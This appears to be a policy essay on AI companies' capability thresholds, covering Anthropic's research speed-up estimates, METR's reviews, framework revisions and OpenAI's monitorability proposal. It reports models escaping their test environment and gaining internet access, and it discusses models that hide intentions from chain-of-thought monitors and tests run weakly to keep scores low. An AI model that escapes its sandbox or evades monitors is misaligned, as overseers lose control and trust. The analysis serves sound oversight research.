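### A dispute over the early warning

Anthropic also has an early-warning threshold for AI research. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

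METR read both versions. Using figures from the private one, it calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold by then.

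Those two judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. According to Zvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

No measurement of this kind can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so whether a company raises an alarm depends on how it handles uncertainty. METR's central estimate for the index was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A company would have raised an alarm if its rule was to act when the upper end of the interval passed 2, but not if it waited for the central estimate or the lower end to do so. Acting on the upper end is the most sensible of the three rules for an early warning, which leads mainly to closer study and preparation.

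Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, replied to METR the day it published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research but it was hard to say exactly how much. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also promised a report within weeks on the pace of progress at Anthropic, including where the company stood against its scaling policy.

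### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

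McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk. This argument supports hiding training methods more than it supports hiding how fast scores are rising. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace soon, and wants developers to compete to publish the most information.

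Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement far more than METR would like. The evidence was inconclusive even to those with full access. Much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

### What employees report

Developers can ask their staff how much AI helps them, which takes less work than fitting a trend and gives an immediate answer. At Anthropic, the reported gains have risen quickly. An earlier survey of heavy users found a median productivity gain of 2 times and a mean of more than 3, according to wunan. Staff then reported a gain of about 4 times with Mythos Preview. Later polls and interviews gave figures of about 6 times with Mythos 5 and about 12 times with the company's most capable internal model, according to The Indian Express. The later figures came partly from informal Slack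 polls, so they don't form a consistent series.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what "4x" would mean. On one reading, Anthropic would be just as well off if it lost all its AI tools but every technical employee could work four times as fast, including in meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood Research considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

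METR also considered the survey in Anthropic's February report weak evidence, because few people answered, the questions were coarse, and their framing may have influenced the replies. Earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see, including this survey and Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

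A twelvefold gain in productivity could still fit with a twofold gain in progress. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is:

Speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

If AI makes 55% of the work (*f*) 12 times faster (*s*), the whole project goes about twice as fast. The other 45% might be waiting for experiments to finish or deciding which to run. Even if AI did its share instantly, the overall speed-up would rise only to 2.2. Further gains would depend on AI taking on more kinds of work. Staff who rate their own productivity may not notice how much of the project's time is still spent waiting.

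### Counting code and automated work

Records of what people produce don't depend on their impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. But the amount of research that a line of code represents varies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

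Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure is still informative. He finds that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that colleagues disagree. Claude checked the mathematics, but no human reviewer did.

The assumption about quality matters a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that research output rises with the cube root of the amount of useful code, because coding is only part of the job. Eight times as much useful code would then double output. But if AI wrote twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing, there would be only four times as much useful code, and output would rise by a factor of 1.6.

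Anthropic also tracks how much of its research and development Claude leads. This kind of automation index shows whether people are handing over more of their work, and it can rise well before benchmark scores change. But it doesn't measure speed. If AI took over a quarter of the work and did it instantly, the whole project would go only a third faster. The index also depends on how its makers divide research into tasks and weight them.

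AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its research to the same extent. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the same report, the company estimated that AI had not doubled the speed of its research.

### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have published a different kind of evidence: their agents' success rates on tasks that their own staff needed done. In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly results from January to July, broken down by how long the tasks would take a person. Google released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, covering a single period. In November, OpenAI extended its series and changed its method.

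Naam uses these charts to argue that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He finds that models could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that convert an index score into a time horizon are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure. He also cites a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who estimated from Anthropic's index that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

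Exponential growth would soon close even a 33-fold gap, which is about five doublings, or a year and a half at 3.6 months each. Naam's more important claim is therefore that the gap widened from June to October, because OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly than the trend on METR's chart.

Four months is a short time, and the tasks may have changed. Staff who find that a model can handle easy work will start giving it harder or vaguer work, so the model's success rate can stay flat even as the model improves. A benchmark avoids this because every model gets the same tasks. OpenAI could check for this by keeping a sample of old tasks and running each new model on them.

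The figures also look especially low because they use an 80% success rate. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that take people two to four hours. If we place that result at three hours and draw the kind of curve METR uses through it and Naam's 16 minutes at 80%, the 50% horizon is a little over two hours. This estimate is rough because Naam adjusted the 16-minute figure for faulty tasks, while the 46% is unadjusted.

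Short time horizons on real work don't rule out a large speed-up. Suppose a researcher has ten jobs that would each take 15 minutes, and a model does eight of them correctly. Checking all ten takes 30 minutes and redoing the two failures takes another 30, so the researcher finishes in one hour instead of two and a half. This fits METR's finding that Anthropic gained mainly from assistance. Naam's evidence is much stronger against the claim that AI can already run long research projects alone than against a large speed-up.

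### Spending, discoveries and feedback

Time horizons don't show what happens when someone spends more on a task. In a note for METR, Tom Cunningham surveys measures that compare agents with people at different levels of spending. One way to build an expenditure horizon would be to find the budget above which people do better than the model. For example, a model might be the better choice for research problems with a budget of up to $500, while people do better with larger budgets. If that limit rose to $5,000 within a year, AI would be able to replace people on much larger projects.

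Such a measure would help show when buying computing power becomes cheaper than hiring researchers. But that point would also move when companies cut their prices, even if the models were no better, so testers would have to report results at fixed prices as well.

Outsiders can also look in public records for signs that progress is speeding up. Cunningham and Nate Rush did this with discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Anyone can check these records, which measure results rather than effort. But companies may keep their best algorithms secret, and the number of discoveries can rise simply because more people are looking for them.

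A doubled pace is dangerous partly because it might keep rising. Parker Whitfill and Cunningham discuss a model of whether AI's contribution to research could become self-sustaining. That depends mainly on whether AI speeds up research faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose the first 15 index points take 12 months, and each 15-point gain makes research 50% faster. The next three steps would take 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months. But if each step also required 50% more research than the one before, every step would take 12 months.

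METR looked for limits that might hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months and found no significant ones in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments. METR's staff changed their minds about several of these limits as they learned more, so they don't have much confidence in this finding. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

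## Should thresholds be fixed before the capabilities appear?

Anthropic set a threshold for the pace of AI research well before its models came near it. When the models approached it, Anthropic and METR drew somewhat different conclusions from much the same evidence. Companies have rewritten or removed other thresholds that proved awkward. Such changes can be a sensible response to new knowledge or a way to avoid keeping a promise, and companies have only partly explained their reasons.

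### What the companies changed

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy described a dangerous level of hacking ability but put off choosing a threshold and matching safeguards. Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the category without choosing either. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic still tests for hacking ability, but no result commits it to stronger safeguards. Two months after version 3.0, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step attack.

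Anthropic said the delay was because the threshold wasn't yet clear, which is a measurement problem. That can't fully explain why it dropped the category, because OpenAI and Google wrote cyber thresholds with similar evidence, and Anthropic's draft wording was about as specific as Google's.

Version 3.0 also dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anterola and colleagues quote the company's view that safety is "a collective action problem", in which the overall risk depends on several developers. This reason is competitive but not necessarily selfish, because a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one.

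Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research changed too. Its 2024 policy named two danger signs: a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and a dramatic acceleration of progress. In May 2026, METR objected that the company's February report had overlooked a large speed-up short of full automation. By August, Anthropic was comparing its pace of progress with a doubled pace. The change seems to reflect better knowledge, though outsiders will find it harder to check a company's pace than whether a model can do a particular job.

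OpenAI adopted its first framework in December 2023. According to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the framework limited the development or release of models based on their level of risk. Persuasion was one of the risk categories. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk when it revised the framework in April 2025.

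OpenAI brought harmful manipulation back in May 2026, in the separate framework it wrote to comply with the law. It says its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. The company's later remark that manipulation is hard to measure before release may explain why it has no threshold for manipulation, but doesn't prove that this was the reason in 2025.

OpenAI also faced competition that year. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Better tools can speed up reviews, as can commercial pressure, so the timing doesn't show whether competition drove the changes.

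OpenAI gave clearer reasons for the rewrite it announced in August 2026, citing the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might be Critical. It said it wanted rules that covered training as well as release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. "For AI, you should expect the unexpected," said Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. OpenAI learned from the accident, but its tests should have helped it foresee what happened.

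| Date | Change | What is known about the reason | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion | It later called manipulation hard to measure before release | Evidence doesn't decide |
| April 2025 | OpenAI may relax its rules if a rival takes more risk | The rival's conduct is the stated condition | Competitive pressure |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its cyber category | It had earlier called the threshold unclear | Evidence doesn't decide |
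| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | It sees risk as depending on several developers | Competitive pressure |
| By August 2026 | Anthropic compares its research pace with a doubling | METR had criticised its earlier analysis | Probably better knowledge |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announces a rewrite | A break-in, and a model that might be Critical | Better knowledge, after failed measurement |

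OpenAI never promised that its thresholds would stay fixed, and its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the framework "a living document". In *Our principles*, the company argues that it must keep updating its positions because the future is unpredictable, and promises to be open about when, how and why its principles change. That promise is useful only if the explanation comes with the change, because readers who have to reconstruct the reason a year later can't tell whether OpenAI was correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment.

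### The case for an early commitment

Holden Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, argues for commitments made in advance. A developer commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, and to delaying the model if necessary. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still agree on what to do if it does.

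Companies should also find it easier to agree to thresholds before they know what those thresholds will cost them. Suppose a company sees a 20% chance that its next model will cross a threshold and require a delay costing $5 billion. Promising that delay in advance has an expected cost of $1 billion. Once the model has crossed, the delay would cost the full $5 billion, and the managers who have to approve it can probably name the customers they will lose. Before any model has crossed, a company also doesn't know whether it or a rival will bear the cost first.

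In METR's review of twelve company policies, cited by Anterola and colleagues, nine companies had set conditions for halting a model's release and eight for halting its development.

The best evidence that such promises can work comes from OpenAI. It wrote its current definition of Critical in April 2025, sixteen months before it had a model that might qualify. When OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level, it paused the internal work that fell short of its new security requirements, and a significant number of those workloads were still paused eleven days later. The company accepted this disruption before the evidence was complete, which is what an early warning is supposed to achieve. But the break-in the month before had also frightened the company, so the written threshold wasn't the only reason for the pause.

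Anthropic's pledge to pause is the obvious counterexample, since the company made it early and withdrew it when competition intensified. An early commitment that only its author enforces can make backing down embarrassing but can't prevent it. Publishing the pledge still had some value, because everyone could see that Anthropic had withdrawn it, whereas a company that never makes a promise can lower its standards without anyone noticing.

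The second advantage is that outsiders can check a company's decision against a limit it wrote down earlier, though in practice they rarely can. OpenAI's threshold, for example, contains no score. Its internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders make the final decision and can reject that advice, with a board committee overseeing the result. Outsiders can more easily check whether OpenAI followed this procedure than whether it reached the right answer.

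Procedures also depend on the people who carry them out. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, the month of the break-in. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Guesses about harm

The most basic objection is that nobody knows in advance which abilities will matter. Even Pachocki, who has OpenAI's internal data, concedes in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that perhaps nobody is testing yet for the next transformative abilities.

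The break-in at Hugging Face is an example. OpenAI's cyber thresholds described what models could do to hardened targets. They didn't cover models leaving their test environment without being told to, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. A better list of dangerous abilities wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the danger also came from what the models did without instructions.

A developer can reply that it never meant its thresholds to be complete. It can keep them for the dangers it has thought of and add a general rule for the rest, such as stopping work whenever a model gets out of its test environment. OpenAI later did something close to this. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a flaw in the network's settings and got limited access to the internet. The Chinese technology outlet IT Home reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for eleven days.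 The pause did not depend on a model reaching a new capability level.

But a rule about incidents takes effect only after something has gone wrong, so it suits dangers that begin with small, recoverable failures. It is little use against a stolen model or a biological weapon, where the first incident could be the disaster, so for those dangers a threshold guessed in advance is better than none.

### Uneven abilities

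A threshold usually describes several abilities, and models don't acquire them together. OpenAI's Critical level, for example, covers finding unknown flaws and turning them into working attacks without human help. Suppose one model finds such flaws reliably but can't exploit them, and another can exploit any flaw that someone shows it. Neither crosses the threshold, but a criminal with both models, or with one and some skill, might do as much damage as a model that crosses it.

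Real models can be just as uneven. A decision based on GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the break-in would be the opposite of one based on its failures on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network.

Developers can reduce this problem by attaching a separate response to each component ability, as Apollo Research recommends with precursor capabilities. This creates a longer list of limits, each with its own tests and possible false alarms. It also gives developers more chances to argue that a particular alarm doesn't matter.

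### Tests that become targets

When people are rewarded for their score on a measure, they tend to improve the score instead of what it stands for. This pushes scores up on an ordinary leaderboard, but a danger threshold creates the opposite incentive, because a company that wants to release its model would prefer a low score.

A company can get a low score without cheating, because a smaller token budget lowers the score. Suppose a tenfold larger budget improved results by 59%, the largest gain on the simulated company network. A model that completed 32 of 50 tasks with that budget would complete only about 20 with the smaller one. If the threshold were 30 tasks, the choice of budget would decide whether the company had to act. A threshold therefore needs a fixed budget, set of tools and standard of effort, all chosen before the test.

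Keeping the tasks secret helps prevent memorisation, but it doesn't stop the company that owns them from testing half-heartedly. To guard against that, someone else has to run the test or at least repeat it. Anterola and colleagues want companies to use the same measurement procedure and minimum threshold, so that independent auditors can compare their results. Companies could still set stricter limits.

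### Numbers that are precisely wrong

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an August 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor time horizons really measure capability. The index rises roughly in a straight line and time horizons rise exponentially, but the essay treats them as essentially the same trend plotted on different scales. On an interval scale, such as seconds, equal distances represent equal amounts. Nobody has shown that this is true of an index point or a doubling of the time horizon.

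The choice of scale matters a good deal for some thresholds. Imagine that the best models have time horizons of 4, 8 and 16 hours in three successive years. The second gain is twice the first in hours, but the two gains are equal in doublings. A rule that called for a pause whenever progress sped up would therefore apply if progress were measured in hours but not if it were measured in doublings, even though everyone agreed on the results.

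This objection applies less to a threshold for the level of ability than to a threshold for its pace. To decide whether a model has passed 16 hours, testers only need to rank models correctly, so any scale that preserves the ranking gives the same answer. Anthropic's threshold of two years of progress in one year also requires the distances between models on the scale to be meaningful, so the objection applies to it in full.

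Vaguely worded thresholds avoid false precision, but they postpone the argument over where the limit lies until a company has a finished model to sell. A provisional number with a rule for changing it would be better. The company could revise the number whenever it learned something, as long as the change applied only to models whose training had not yet begun. It could then correct a bad guess without excusing a model that had just crossed the threshold. It would sometimes have to hold back a model under a limit it no longer believed in, but an outside reviewer could grant exceptions.

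### When a rival has crossed the line

Competition creates a different problem, because a company may not want to be the only one keeping to its threshold, even if it is confident in it. OpenAI addressed this openly in April 2025. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes a clause that allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards".

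OpenAI set four conditions for the adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably meant more protective than the rival's, though OpenAI didn't specify.

There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If a rival's model is as capable and as easy to get but has no safeguards, the criminals whom OpenAI turns away can use that one. OpenAI's strict safeguards would then inconvenience its customers and prevent little harm. But the argument depends on the two models being close substitutes. If 30 of every 100 criminals wouldn't have used the rival's model, perhaps because it was harder to set up or worse at their task, relaxing the safeguards would help those 30.

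The clause could also weaken standards step by step. Suppose five companies relax their safeguards one after another, and each raises the overall risk by 2%, which it doesn't consider meaningful. Together they raise it by about 10%. Each later company could still truthfully claim to be more careful than the first one that relaxed its safeguards.

OpenAI may also be unable to meet its own first condition. In November 2026, it said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Testers can probe a rival's public product for missing safeguards, but they can't see how the rival protects its model files or monitors models during training.

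The other companies reason similarly. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's position that its framework will reduce society's risk effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. That is true, but it supports a common minimum standard at least as much as it supports an exemption. A company that wants an exemption could make the clause safer by naming the evidence that would justify it and letting a government institute decide whether the evidence is good enough.

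### Reports, safety cases and outside evaluators

Instead of fixing a limit, a company can publish regular reports on the risks from its models. A report can cover abilities that nobody thought of when the company wrote its policy, and it can explain uncertain evidence at length. But the company then decides what is acceptable after it has seen the results. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 report on AI research was also worded more confidently than the private version, which would have misled anyone who read only the public one.

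A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. It is more demanding than a capability threshold because the company has to justify continuing, rather than being free to continue until a test gives it a reason to stop. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September escape, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

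OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases, but concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Aircraft engineers can rely on decades of data about how metal fails, but no such data exist for a model that hasn't been built yet.

Besides reviewing safety at each stage, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training environment. This tests the safeguards directly, but somebody still has to decide how many failed escapes are enough to show that they work. Safety cases therefore still need a threshold, but it applies to the strength of the evidence rather than the model's ability.

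Outside evaluators could judge that evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether training rewarded models for working covertly against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. It would be hard to answer any of these questions from a public benchmark score.

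The terms limit what the public will learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so.

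Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers the four organisations credible. But he argues that it falls short of the September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI instead presents the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits.

Evaluators with deep access can notice a danger that no threshold covers, which is a big advantage over a fixed test. If a company never set a limit, though, evaluators are much less useful for holding it to account, because they can report a worrying finding but can't point to a promise the company has broken.

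### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed two principles for the whole industry in a post by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. The first is that developers should limit how far superintelligent systems exceed people, and raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI wants to measure progress with perplexity and other tests.

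The company wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to centre on monitorability, or how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitors now rely heavily on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Cheating, for example, is easier to detect when the model writes that it intends to cheat. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Pachocki gives a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors as an example of a milestone that would let developers pass a limit.

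This proposal avoids much of the guesswork in earlier thresholds, because developers wouldn't have to predict whether the next dangerous ability will be in biology or hacking. They would stop at an agreed level of general ability until they could see what their models were doing. The monitoring condition is also relevant to the break-in at Hugging Face, where the models acted without instructions and OpenAI wasn't watching closely enough. It is less relevant to theft, because a thief could run a stolen model without any monitor.

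Monitorability would also become a target, and here the company would want a high score. A developer that trained its model against the monitor might teach it to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning, which would raise the score without reducing the danger. Even without such training, if the monitor caught all 300 cheating attempts planted by testers, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1% (with 95% confidence). Planted attempts may also be easier to spot than a model's own.

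The larger weakness is that OpenAI left much unspecified. PYMNTS pointed out that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. The Greek outlet InfoCom, relaying a TechCrunch article, notes that the 30 November post doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would have. It adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

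The writer Stephen Downes dismissed it the next day as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism of the first principle is fair as it stands, because a limit that developers can raise whenever their own confidence grows will hold them back only when they already want to stop. The criticism is too harsh on the second principle, which would restrict developers once they had agreed on a level and a test.

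Others had been more welcoming when OpenAI published its perplexity figures. Thezvi quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing development but thought it much better than computing power alone. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for the data and said Anthropic had shared less.

OpenAI's main argument for common standards is competition. According to A News, the company cited the cost of its September pause and argued that shared rules would let developers be cautious without falling behind. Anthropic faces the same pressure. It has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. These pauses show that companies will sometimes slow down without a shared threshold, but each company decided for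 itself when to pause and when to resume.

Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI had already called in September for international standards with shared definitions of good evidence. On the day of the November proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight. Such a law could provide the enforcement that OpenAI's proposal lacks, but legislators or regulators would still have to choose the first limit and decide what counts as adequate monitoring.
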